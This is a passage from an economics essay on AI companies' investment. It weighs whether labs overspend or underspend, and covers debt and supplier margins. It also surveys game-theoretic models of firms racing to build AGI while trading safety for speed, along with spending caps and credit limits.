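| It builds now | 35 | −10 |

Each firm does better by building now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build, and together they expect to lose 20 instead of gaining 60. Half the time, demand is low and their data centres earn a fifth of what they cost, a loss the firms would have avoided if both had waited.

Shortages can add to the rush. The BIS annual report warns that firms may sign long contracts to secure scarce chips and power, which leaves them more exposed if demand disappoints. Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?* reports that about half of Anthropic's hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments fall due before the end of 2030.

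Debt makes it harder for a firm to survive a disappointment. If equipment that cost 100 falls in value to 60, a firm that borrowed 30 can still repay it, but one that borrowed 70 can't and may have to sell. AI chips are specialised, so the likeliest buyers are other AI firms, which may also be short of money. The sale could push the price down to 45, and then a third firm that had borrowed 50 couldn't repay either. In the BIS working paper, the losses from such forced sales grow with debt.

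In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees expected AI companies to rely more on debt because their investment plans were outgrowing their cash flows, but thought the risks to the wider economy appeared moderate. Signs of strain have emerged since. In mid-October, according to Yicai, the yield on some bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, briefly reached about 16%, which means investors saw a real risk of default.

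Firms also depend on one another. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, found that 55% of the investment that AI firms received between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Of the deals between AI firms, 46% by value were between a supplier and its customer. Such deals can help a firm secure chips or help an investor judge a company that outsiders don't understand well. But if one laboratory fails, its suppliers may lose both a customer and an investment. The BIS working paper finds that one firm's failure can spread in this way, especially when a few firms are at the centre of the network.

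Some of what investors lose in a bust is not lost to society. When a bankrupt firm sells its chips for half of what they are worth, the buyer gains what the seller loses, and the chips work as well as before. The losses to society are equipment that nobody uses, projects abandoned halfway and damage to the rest of the economy if lenders cut back. The BIS annual report points out that the booms in canals, railways and dotcom companies each followed a real breakthrough, attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify and ended in recession. But a railway that ruins its shareholders can still be worth building if passengers gain enough, because commercial returns are only part of what society gains.

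### The case that AI companies invest too little

Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about improvements to AI models. They use a *logit* model of demand, in which each software developer's choice of AI model depends on capability, price and a random element of personal taste. A better model therefore attracts more developers, but never all of them. Developers can also choose an alternative that earns the leading laboratories no profit, such as an open-weight model sold at cost.

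Suppose one laboratory makes its model slightly better. Let θ measure how strongly customers respond to capability and λ how strongly they respond to price. The laboratory's market share is s, and the share of the no-profit alternative is s₀.

1. The better model draws customers from every alternative in proportion to its market share. Rivals lose profit equal to θ × the laboratory's revenue × their profit margin × their combined share, which is 1 − s₀ − s. This is the business stealing.
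2. A 1% improvement is worth as much to a customer as a price cut of θ/λ percent. Customers therefore gain θ/λ × the laboratory's revenue. This is the uncaptured benefit.
3. Dividing the first amount by the second gives

business stealing / uncaptured benefits = λ × margin × (1 − s₀ − s)

4. If every laboratory charges its most profitable price, the margin is 1/(λ(1 − s)). The ratio then becomes

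(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s)

If customers respond more strongly to capability (a higher θ), they switch more readily to a better model. The laboratory that built it then takes more profit from its rivals, but the improvement is also worth more to customers. These two effects cancel out, so the rapid loss of market share on OpenRouter doesn't by itself show that laboratories invest too much.

In the data, three leading laboratories have about 27% of the market each, and alternatives that earn them nothing have the other 19%. Each laboratory's rivals therefore have 54% of the market, out of the 73% that the laboratory doesn't have, so the ratio is 0.54/0.73, or 0.74. If rivals had all of those customers, business stealing and uncaptured benefits would be equal. Because some customers use the alternatives, uncaptured benefits are larger, and society values a small improvement 17% more than the laboratory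 does.

The ratio in the last step can never exceed one, because the assumptions about demand and pricing guarantee that laboratories invest too little. Market shares affect only the size of the shortfall. The formula in step 3 is a better test because it uses observed margins instead of assuming that laboratories set the most profitable prices. With gross margins of 40% to 80% and several estimates of λ, Zhang and colleagues still get ratios below one, from 0.15 to 0.89.

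Those estimates are uncertain because laboratories rarely change a model's price once it is on sale. The main estimate of λ is 0.69, which would mean customers care so little about price that laboratories could earn more by charging more. Other methods give values up to about 2. At a margin of 80%, λ would have to exceed 2.3 for business stealing to be the larger force, so the result has limited room for error.

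### Why the two results differ

The BIS working paper studies firms that compete for lasting control of a market. In the OpenRouter analysis, by contrast, laboratories gain and lose customers gradually and can win them back with their next model. The difference matters because in a race for lasting control, a small lead can be very valuable to the winner but worth little to anyone else.

Suppose two laboratories are about to make the same discovery, and the first to make it gets a permanent monopoly worth 100. A laboratory that spends enough to finish a month before its rival gains the whole 100, but society only gets the discovery a month sooner. Even if the discovery is worth 1,000 to society, getting it a month sooner is worth only about 8 at a discount rate of 10% a year. In this case, business stealing is far larger than uncaptured benefits. If transformative AI gave one company a permanent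 lead, the race to build it might look like this.

Whether investment is excessive also depends on how social gain is measured. Zhang and colleagues count customers' gains in full, whereas the surplus in the BIS annual report leaves them out. The invented example with five firms showed that this choice alone can change the conclusion from too little investment to too much. The OpenRouter analysis counts gains to software developers but not to the people who use their products. It also leaves out the losses from a bust and the danger that faster progress might create, which would count against investment.

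High profit margins could also reverse the result. Price competition reduces business stealing by leaving rivals with less profit to lose. If laboratories kept prices well above the level the model predicts, each customer they took from a rival would cost that rival more profit.

The two papers also consider different decisions. Zhang and colleagues ask whether an existing laboratory should make its model slightly better while its rivals' plans stay the same, not whether there should be so many laboratories. As in Loury's patent race, there might be too many laboratories even if each one underinvests in its next model. To allow for rivals' reactions, they also simulated laboratories choosing when to release new models. More frequent releases would again have been better for society, although the simulation had a stable solution only for some release costs.

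So both results could be right. There seems to be a fairly good case that laboratories underinvest in ordinary improvements to models that customers can choose between. They seem more likely to overinvest when they spend to secure a permanent lead, or build data centres before anyone knows how much demand there will be. We don't know how much of the industry's spending belongs in each group, so it isn't clear whether AI companies as a whole spend too much.

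### Payments to suppliers and staff

A company's spending is also a poor measure of the resources it uses up. When a laboratory pays $100 for a chip that cost $40 to design and make, society has used up $40 worth of work and materials. The other $60 is a transfer from the laboratory's investors to the chip maker's. Posner avoided this complication by assuming that contestants can buy lobbyists and lawyers at constant cost. But chips and AI researchers are scarce, so racing pushes up their price.

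Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, reported an operating profit of about 63% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2025. Francis puts Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 at $96.2 billion, so at the same margin its operating profit would have been about $60 billion. Servers and networking equipment account for 65% of Google's infrastructure spending. If all the suppliers of that equipment were as profitable as Nvidia, they would keep about $41 of every $100 Google spent on infrastructure. The true figure is probably lower, because Google designs many of its own chips and most equipment makers have smaller margins.

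In a raffle, a higher chip price lowers the share of spending that is a real cost to society. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100 by buying chips that each cost 1 to make, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of the chips. Each firm spends 25, whatever the price. If the price is 1, they buy 50 chips, which take resources worth 50 to make. If the price is 2, they buy 25 chips, which take resources worth 25, and the chip maker earns a profit of 25. The dissipation ratio is 0.5 in both cases, but society loses half as much at the higher price, provided the chips have no other use.

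But chips also do useful work, so a high price can prevent worthwhile investment. If a chip costs 1 to make and sells for 2, a laboratory won't buy it for a project that would be worth 1.5 to society. This tends to make spending too low, as do benefits that laboratories don't capture. When factories are already making as many chips as they can, the cost to society of using a chip is the value of what someone else would have done with it. According to TechNode Global, Chia Der Jiun, who heads Singapore's central bank, has blamed the race for increasing the unit cost of computing and making companies compete for scarce chips and energy.

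The same reasoning applies to researchers. Most research spending goes to pay, and the number of trained scientists responds slowly to demand, so much of any extra funding raises wages instead of producing more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee estimated that studies ignoring this effect may overstate the benefits of American government research funding by 30–50%. Raising an AI researcher's pay from $1 million to $5 million is likewise mostly a transfer if the researcher does the same work. If the higher pay attracts someone from a university, society loses the teaching and research they would have done there.

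Deals between suppliers and laboratories make the accounts even harder to interpret. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledged that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia", according to Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026). *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how cloud companies earn money twice from the laboratories they fund, through rising share values and through high-margin sales of computing power. In both arrangements, the buyer's recorded spending can be much larger than the cost of producing what it bought.

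Suppliers' profits and researchers' pay can become prizes that people compete for, just as bribes can. Several companies now design chips to compete with Nvidia's, for example. But new chip designers and researchers also increase the supply of chips and research labor, which lowers prices and makes more research possible.

If two laboratories each have 100 researchers spend a year finding the same training method in secret, society loses whatever the second group could have done instead. Nobody has measured how much AI research is duplicated. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three-quarters of what laboratories spend on new models each year only offsets the value that existing models lose, mostly to rivals. The estimate doesn't measure duplication, because a new model may be much better than the one it replaces. To measure duplication, researchers would need each laboratory's private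 records of what it tried and when.

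## Can rivals use up the prize in danger instead of money?

Rivals can compete by taking risks as well as by spending money. If a reckless winner might cause a catastrophe that destroys the prize, a race can use up much of the prize's expected value even when no rival can raise more money.

Suppose two laboratories have each spent 10 on a race for a prize of 100, have no money left and are equally likely to win. Either could skip a safety test, which would double its odds against its rival, but if it won, there would be a 20% chance of a disaster that destroyed the prize. A laboratory that skips the test while its rival doesn't wins two times out of three, so its expected winnings rise from 50 to 53.3. If both skip it, each expects 40, while a laboratory that alone kept testing would expect 33.3. Both therefore skip the test, and their combined expected winnings fall from 100 to 80. The dissipation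 ratio stays at 0.2 because it counts only outlays.

### More teams and more information

Much later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). The model doesn't include money. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

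A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures the teams' *enmity*. A team doesn't care who succeeds when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose n teams choose the same safety level, s, and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own.

1. Each team wins with probability 1/n.
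2. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so each unit of safety given up gains it s × e/μ.
3. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins. Each unit therefore costs it 1/n.
4. The gain equals the cost when s = μ/(e × n).

Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win and so bears less of the loss from its own recklessness. This resembles the raffle, where each buyer bears less of the loss from an extra ticket as the number of buyers grows.

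The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2, so differences in capability can be twice what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when they would gain by cutting safety. A team that knows its capability is low takes more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only enough risk to keep the second team from overtaking it, so its safety level depends on the size of its lead. If the top two teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions. Disaster is then certain and destroys the whole prize, much as two equal rivals in an all-pay auction spend its full value.

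Adding teams can reduce the danger. If e is 0.5, μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only teams with low capability take risks in this case, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be one of them. Lower enmity always helps. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving e cuts the chance of disaster from the 60% in the table to 20%.

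### Why firms might race towards a loss

In that model, a disaster is no worse than never having had the prize. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms for which reaching AGI can be worse than getting nothing. The industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its part between speed and safety. As the number of firms rises, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

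This can be rational. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, but a catastrophe costs every firm 200, whoever causes it. If the risk of catastrophe is 40%, winning has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. If a rival wins, the firm bears the same risk but gets none of the benefit, so its expected value is −0.4 × 200 = −80. Each firm would therefore rather win than let another firm win, though all would be better off if nobody reached AGI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms race "because other firms are racing."

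Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk from AGI once it arrives reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms put some of them into safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI riskier in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

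Making the catastrophe worse may not stop the race. If each firm lost 2,000 in a catastrophe instead of 200, winning would be worth −740 and losing −800. The difference is still 60, so a firm has as much reason to race as before. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the loss cancels out in the same way in a model where two rivals choose when to deploy AGI. A larger catastrophe doesn't make them wait longer, but it lowers the expected payoff from deploying. This widens what Tan calls the "suicide region," the range of conditions in which rivals deploy at an expected loss. Tan proposes making the firm that deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm, so that the loss no longer falls equally on both rivals, or sharing the prize so that there is less to gain from being first.

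The cancellation depends on a firm's restraint having no effect on the risk. Suppose a rival would take more care without competition, so that the risk would fall from 40% to 30% if the firm held back. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 200, the firm would still race, because winning would be worth −20 and holding back −60. If the loss were 2,000, the firm would hold back, because winning would be worth −740 and holding back −600.

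This probably explains most of the disagreement between Tan and RAND. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If being first is worth more than the perceived risk of accelerating, both accelerate, although both would be better off if they slowed down together. If the perceived risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but mutual restraint becomes stable too. Tan attributes the different results to timing, because the countries in RAND's model choose before the race starts, while the rivals in Tan's are already racing. But timing matters mainly because a country that assumes its rival will deploy anyway can't make itself much safer by waiting.

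### Will a rival notice if a firm stops?

Leaders of AI companies have described their own position similarly. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two firms would go without any agreement. Each firm develops its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the leading firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms are level, each wants to continue as long as further progress raises its profit at a faster percentage rate than the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time.

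In one example, a firm's progress raises the revenue available to it by 30% a year, and a firm with a one-year lead gets 73% of that revenue instead of half. If a firm that is level with its rival moved ahead, its growing share would add another 50% a year, so its profit would grow at 80% a year. The hazard rate starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year, reaching 80% after three and a half years.

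| | Development stops after | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Firms split revenue equally, whoever is ahead | 1.0 years | 22% |
| Lower limit with competition | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Upper limit with competition | 3.5 years | 78% |

The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. In one equilibrium, both firms continue to the upper limit. They go no further because a firm left alone at that point would stop immediately, so each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too.

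This reasoning fails if a firm takes long enough to learn that its rival has stopped. Until it finds out, it keeps developing, so the rival loses ground and the danger continues. There is then an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. But in Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, where the hazard rate is 100% a year, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years. Delay alone therefore seems unlikely to sustain an endless race when the danger is that great, though shorter delays can still lead firms to develop past the upper limit while each waits for the other to stop first.

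Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, both firms always race to disaster if each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop at once or race forever. If each puts that chance at 50%, two rational firms race forever at most 4% of the time. These thresholds are low because the danger is extreme. If the hazard rate were 55% instead of 100%, the same formulas imply that neither firm would stop unless each put that chance above about 44%.

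Faster news can also make cooperation harder, because a firm may keep developing until it sees that its rival has stopped. With a hazard rate of 100% and about an 8% chance that the rival is rational, both firms could stop together if news took more than 2.3 years on average. If it took between seven months and 2.3 years, they would always race to disaster. If it took less than seven months, stopping first would be worthwhile, because a rational rival would follow quickly.

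Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information is compatible with the general case for making pauses visible. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose a safety level once, so they can't respond to each other's restraint. Governments might therefore do more good by verifying that laboratories have paused than by publishing how close their capabilities are.

### Keeping pace with safety research

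Firms can also slow down without stopping for good. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety research advances at a steady speed, and there is danger only when AI capabilities are ahead of it. Two firms can race, pause or keep exactly level with safety research.

Suppose developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 30% a year and lowers its rival's at 25%, so both profits grow at 5% a year if both firms race. Safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and the hazard rate is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety research.

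- If the hazard rate is below 2.5% a year, the firms race and can't sustain a safe pace. Keeping level with safety would cost them half of their 5% growth, which is more than the danger costs them.
- Between 2.5% and 15%, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 15%, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium. A firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

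If safety research moved at 80% of top speed, the two thresholds would fall to 1% and 6%, because firms would give up less growth by waiting for it. Faster safety research can therefore reduce the danger both directly and by making restraint more attractive.

Small risks are the hardest to control in this model. A 2% chance of disaster each year doesn't make either firm slow down, but over 20 years it compounds to 33%. The firms count only their own profits, so a risk they tolerate may be far too high for everyone else.

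Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms can hide new models until they release them, one can build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a hazard rate of 5%, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if models stay hidden for no more than about 2.6 years. At a hazard rate of 3%, the limit is about six months.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Firms can race too fast because each wants the prize for itself and because each ignores most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to its rivals. Gan tries to separate these two causes in a model of the *takeoff period*, which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

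In the main scenario, three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and lower the risk to about 6%. Delay helps because safety knowledge accumulates, and a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%.

On those figures, and at Gan's discount rate of 3% a year, the racing laboratories can expect to keep 24% of the value they would have if they finished safely today, compared with 79% under the common rule. By racing, they therefore lose about 70% of what they could expect under the rule, on top of anything they spend.

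The common rule, though, would limit capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a pause. Progress continues mainly because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The best rule that delayed completion by no more than a year would lower the risk only to 47%.

Gan measures the pressure to race by how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory accepts it. With N laboratories,

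required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead raises the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to lose. In the main scenario, r is 0.25%, κ is 7.5% and π is one half.

1. A common rule would accept any month of delay that reduced the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to cover the discounting.
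2. Each of three laboratories counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it needs three times that reduction, or 0.75 points.
3. A laboratory that delays alone also becomes less likely to win the prize. This adds 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

The contest seems to account for almost all the pressure, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on which cause Gan removes first.

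| What Gan removes | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| The contest for the prize | 12% |
| The neglect of harm to rivals | 33% |
| Both | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point reduction that the common rule would achieve. Removing it second lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of that reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the harm it risks will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

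These numbers describe a hypothetical scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Gan fitted the strength of the contest to an assumed racing speed. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first, 20% when it is removed second, and 44% on average. By the same calculation as before, the laboratories would then lose about 16% of the value they could have had, instead of 70%, because of racing.

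If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the laboratories would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates weren't specifically for development at full speed, which should be more dangerous, but the contest's importance still depends on a fairly pessimistic view of the technology.

### The White House accord

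Five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

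Gan concludes that the danger won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much by speeding up. Audits could reduce the risk by making laboratories put more effort into safety. If every laboratory had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But the laboratories would respond by putting all the rest into capability research and serving no customers, which would undo part of the benefit. The model exaggerates this response because it gives laboratories no income from customers during the race.

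The conclusion about speed follows largely from the assumption that audits leave laboratories free to choose their own speed. If an auditor's findings led a board to hold back a model until it was safer, that laboratory would slow down even though the accord sets no speed limit.

A promise by one laboratory to slow down would achieve much less than a common rule. In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories cut its capability research to 0.06% of computing power, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one from the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety, and that all the firms can benefit.

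Gan also finds that sharing research could, in an ideal case, replace a common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear in full a danger that its own research increased. Laboratories would then choose the same slow pace as under the rule. In practice, they publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use the published findings.

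### What another rival adds

The models mostly agree that more rivals mean more danger, but they make different assumptions about what a new rival brings to the race.

| Model | What a new rival brings | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Another team of unknown capability | Usually rises, but can fall if each team knows only its own capability |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No new resources, so every firm has less | Rises |
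| Gan | Its own computing power | Rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four or five |

Gan's figures assume that the industry's total hazard depends on how fast laboratories work, not on how many there are. When a new laboratory joins, each of the others therefore causes a smaller share of the danger, so they race harder. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the others may slow down once there are more than three laboratories. The total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, because a catastrophe could start in more places.

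Fudenberg and Koh study only two firms, but their argument for an upper limit on development also works for more than two. In the example with revenue shares, a third equal firm would raise that limit from 3.5 to 3.9 years and the chance of disaster by then from 78% to 85%. Each firm would have a third of the revenue instead of half, so it could take more from its rivals by moving ahead.

Whether total resources are fixed matters when judging mergers and new entrants. Two laboratories that merge can pool their chips and staff, which is closer to the fixed pool in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. That model implies that the merged company would put a larger share of its resources into safety. A start-up that raises new money and buys its own chips is more like the extra laboratory in Gan's model. But if chips are so scarce that the start-up can get them only by outbidding other laboratories,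 its arrival spreads the same resources among more firms, and the fixed-pool model fits better.

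## What holds spending below the value of the prize?

On average, equal rivals in an all-pay auction together spend as much as the prize is worth, but only if each can raise that much money. Companies have limited budgets, their lenders worry about repayment, and chip makers can't fill every order. These limits usually leave rivals with some profit, although a cap on what each rival may spend can raise total spending.

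### Spending caps

*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) adds a spending limit to an all-pay auction between two unequal rivals. Without a limit, the two firms from earlier, which value the prize at 100 and 50, spend 37.5 in total on average.

Now suppose that neither firm may spend more than 24. If the weaker firm spends 24, the stronger one can at best tie. An even chance at a prize worth 50 is worth 25, so the weaker firm always spends the full 24. The stronger firm must also spend 24 to keep its own even chance, and total spending rises to 48.

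The result depends on where the limit is.

- Between 25 and 50, it leaves the average total at 37.5.
- Between 18.75 and 25, it raises the total.
- Below 18.75, it lowers the total, because two firms spending the limit then spend less than they would have without it.

If two firms value the prize at v₁ and v₂, with v₁ larger, a limit on each firm's spending raises total spending when it lies between v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(4v₁) and v₂/2. If the firms value the prize equally, this range disappears and a limit can't raise the total.

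A lower limit can still raise total spending by attracting another rival. A third firm that values the prize at 45 would stay out of the auction without a limit. With a limit of 14, a one-in-three chance of winning is worth 15 to that firm, so all three firms can spend 14 each, for a total of 42. Che and Gale suggested that limits on research spending might similarly raise the total and bring an innovation sooner.

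*The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap may raise spending once the rivals' valuations are settled, but always lowers expected total spending before they are known. A government that doesn't know how the rivals' valuations differ should therefore expect a cap to reduce spending.

In a raffle between two rivals, a cap on each rival's spending always lowers the total. If they value the prize at $15 trillion and $5 trillion, they spend $3.75 trillion together. Limiting each to $2 trillion would make the weaker rival raise its spending from $0.94 trillion to $1.16 trillion, but the total would fall to $3.16 trillion.

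### Who can raise the money?

Lenders don't set the same limit for every company. Suppose two firms each value a prize at 100 in an all-pay auction. If neither can raise more than 20, both spend 20, for a total of 40. If only one faces that limit, the other can be sure of winning by spending slightly more than 20. The firm with the limit then spends nothing 80% of the time, and total spending averages only 20. Limiting one rival's credit can therefore reduce total spending more than limiting both. The reverse is true in a raffle, where the total is 40 if both firms face the limit and 44.7 if only one does.

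Credit limits vary widely among AI companies. JPMorgan estimated in August 2026 that the largest cloud companies could issue another $1.7 trillion of high-grade bonds, according to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). But S&P had recently downgraded Oracle, and investors were demanding extra interest on its bonds close to the level for junk bonds, the Chinese finance site JRJ reported. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips were in a weaker position still. They were on course to spend about $80 billion on capex and research in 2026 while generating only $30 billion of cash from operations, according to JPMorgan figures in Wallstreetcn.

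Even the largest companies have little cash to spare. Their building plans now nearly match the cash their businesses generate, according to Saxena (2026) in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*. JPMorgan is less worried. It expects the world's listed technology companies to generate $2.2 trillion of operating cash flow in 2026 and spend $1.8 trillion on capex and research. In its view, they borrow mainly because they are also buying back their own shares, which they could stop doing.

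That $400 billion surplus offers limited reassurance because the total includes chip makers, whose cash helps a cloud company only if they lend or invest it. JPMorgan also calculated that a small surplus would remain in 2030 if capex grew by 25% a year and cash flow by 20%, but its credit strategists expect AI capex to nearly double in 2027.

Debt is also a poor way to pay for a gamble. Suppose one of five equal laboratories borrows the $1.6 trillion it would spend in a raffle for $10 trillion, and can repay only if it wins. To break even, the lender would need a winner to repay $8 trillion, five times the loan. Shareholders can accept those odds because they keep the winnings, while a lender wants assets it can sell if the borrower fails.

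The interest on AI loans is consistent with lenders thinking this way. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, had over $200 billion on loan to AI-related companies. The funds charged these companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate and other borrowers 6.1. AI companies' share prices, by contrast, implied exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future cash flows. But both groups could be right if lenders expect data centres to keep enough value to cover the loans whichever company wins.

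### The forecasts for 2028

In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026), a corporate bond manager, suggests that credit may determine how fast AI develops. Several banks expect credit to become a constraint soon. JPMorgan forecasts AI capex of $1.4 trillion in 2027, then much slower growth or none from early 2028, according to 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026), a Chinese news summary. The bank expects companies to raise $450 billion from high-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, and thinks the debt market is close to its capacity. Over the next five years the industry would need another $2.9 trillion of equity, mostly from the companies' own cash flow.

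Other forecasters also expect a slowdown, but they disagree about its size. China National Radio reported in November 2026 that Morgan Stanley expects growth in cloud companies' capex to fall to 12% in 2028, while Capital Economics expects AI investment to shrink by about 10%. Even for 2027, growth forecasts range from about 25% (the research firm Entext) to 50% (Goldman Sachs).

Even if capex plateaued at $1.4 trillion a year, it would total $7 trillion over five years. Five equal rivals in a raffle would spend that much on a prize worth $8.75 trillion, if all the capex counted as outlays. So a slowdown in 2028 might mean that the companies had run short of finance, or that they had reached the level of spending they wanted. Interest rates would help to show which, since a company that wants to build more but can't afford to should be paying a high rate to borrow.

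### Caution and doubt

Risk-averse rivals spend less in a raffle, though the effect is small unless they are very risk-averse. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each would accept as little as 38 for certain in place of an even chance of winning 100. In a standard model where risk aversion doesn't depend on wealth, each spends 23, compared with 25 if they were indifferent to risk. If they would accept as little as 28, each spends 19.

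Large companies' shareholders may not be that cautious, because they can spread their money over many companies. Owning shares in every laboratory protects an investor against backing the wrong one, but not against AI earning much less than hoped, since all the shares would then fall together.

Doubt about whether the prize exists can reduce spending much more. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a $10 trillion prize and a 70% chance of nothing. Five equal rivals who care only about expected profit treat this as a $3 trillion prize and spend $2.4 trillion. If the prize turns out to be real, they will have spent only 24% of its value. In hindsight, competition might look weak, although the rivals spent 80% of the prize's expected value.

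If doubt holds spending down, good news about AI should raise it. Raising the chance of the prize from 30% to 60% would double what these rivals want to spend. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI development, described in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, spending similarly accelerates as human-level AI gets closer.

### Chips and power

A chip shortage reduces the rivals' spending only when suppliers ration chips or deliver late. If it just raises the price, two firms in a raffle for a prize worth 100 still spend 50 in total. But if only 20 chips are available and the supplier sells each firm ten at a price of 1, they spend 20 in total.

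According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but data centres take longer to build. Epoch AI found that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026 out of more than 9 planned by 2029. A gigawatt of data centre capacity typically costs $38 billion to build. JPMorgan expects the industry to add 151 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion, but the money can't buy working data centres until there is electricity to run them.

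### Mergers and agreements

Fewer rivals spend less in total, so mergers should reduce dissipation. But the companies that merge may not benefit. Suppose two of five equal rivals merge in a raffle for $10 trillion, and the new company is no stronger than any of the others. Total spending falls from $8 trillion to $7.5 trillion. The merged company expects a profit of $625 billion, less than the $800 billion the two would have expected in total had they stayed separate. The other three companies gain, because each now faces three rivals instead of four.

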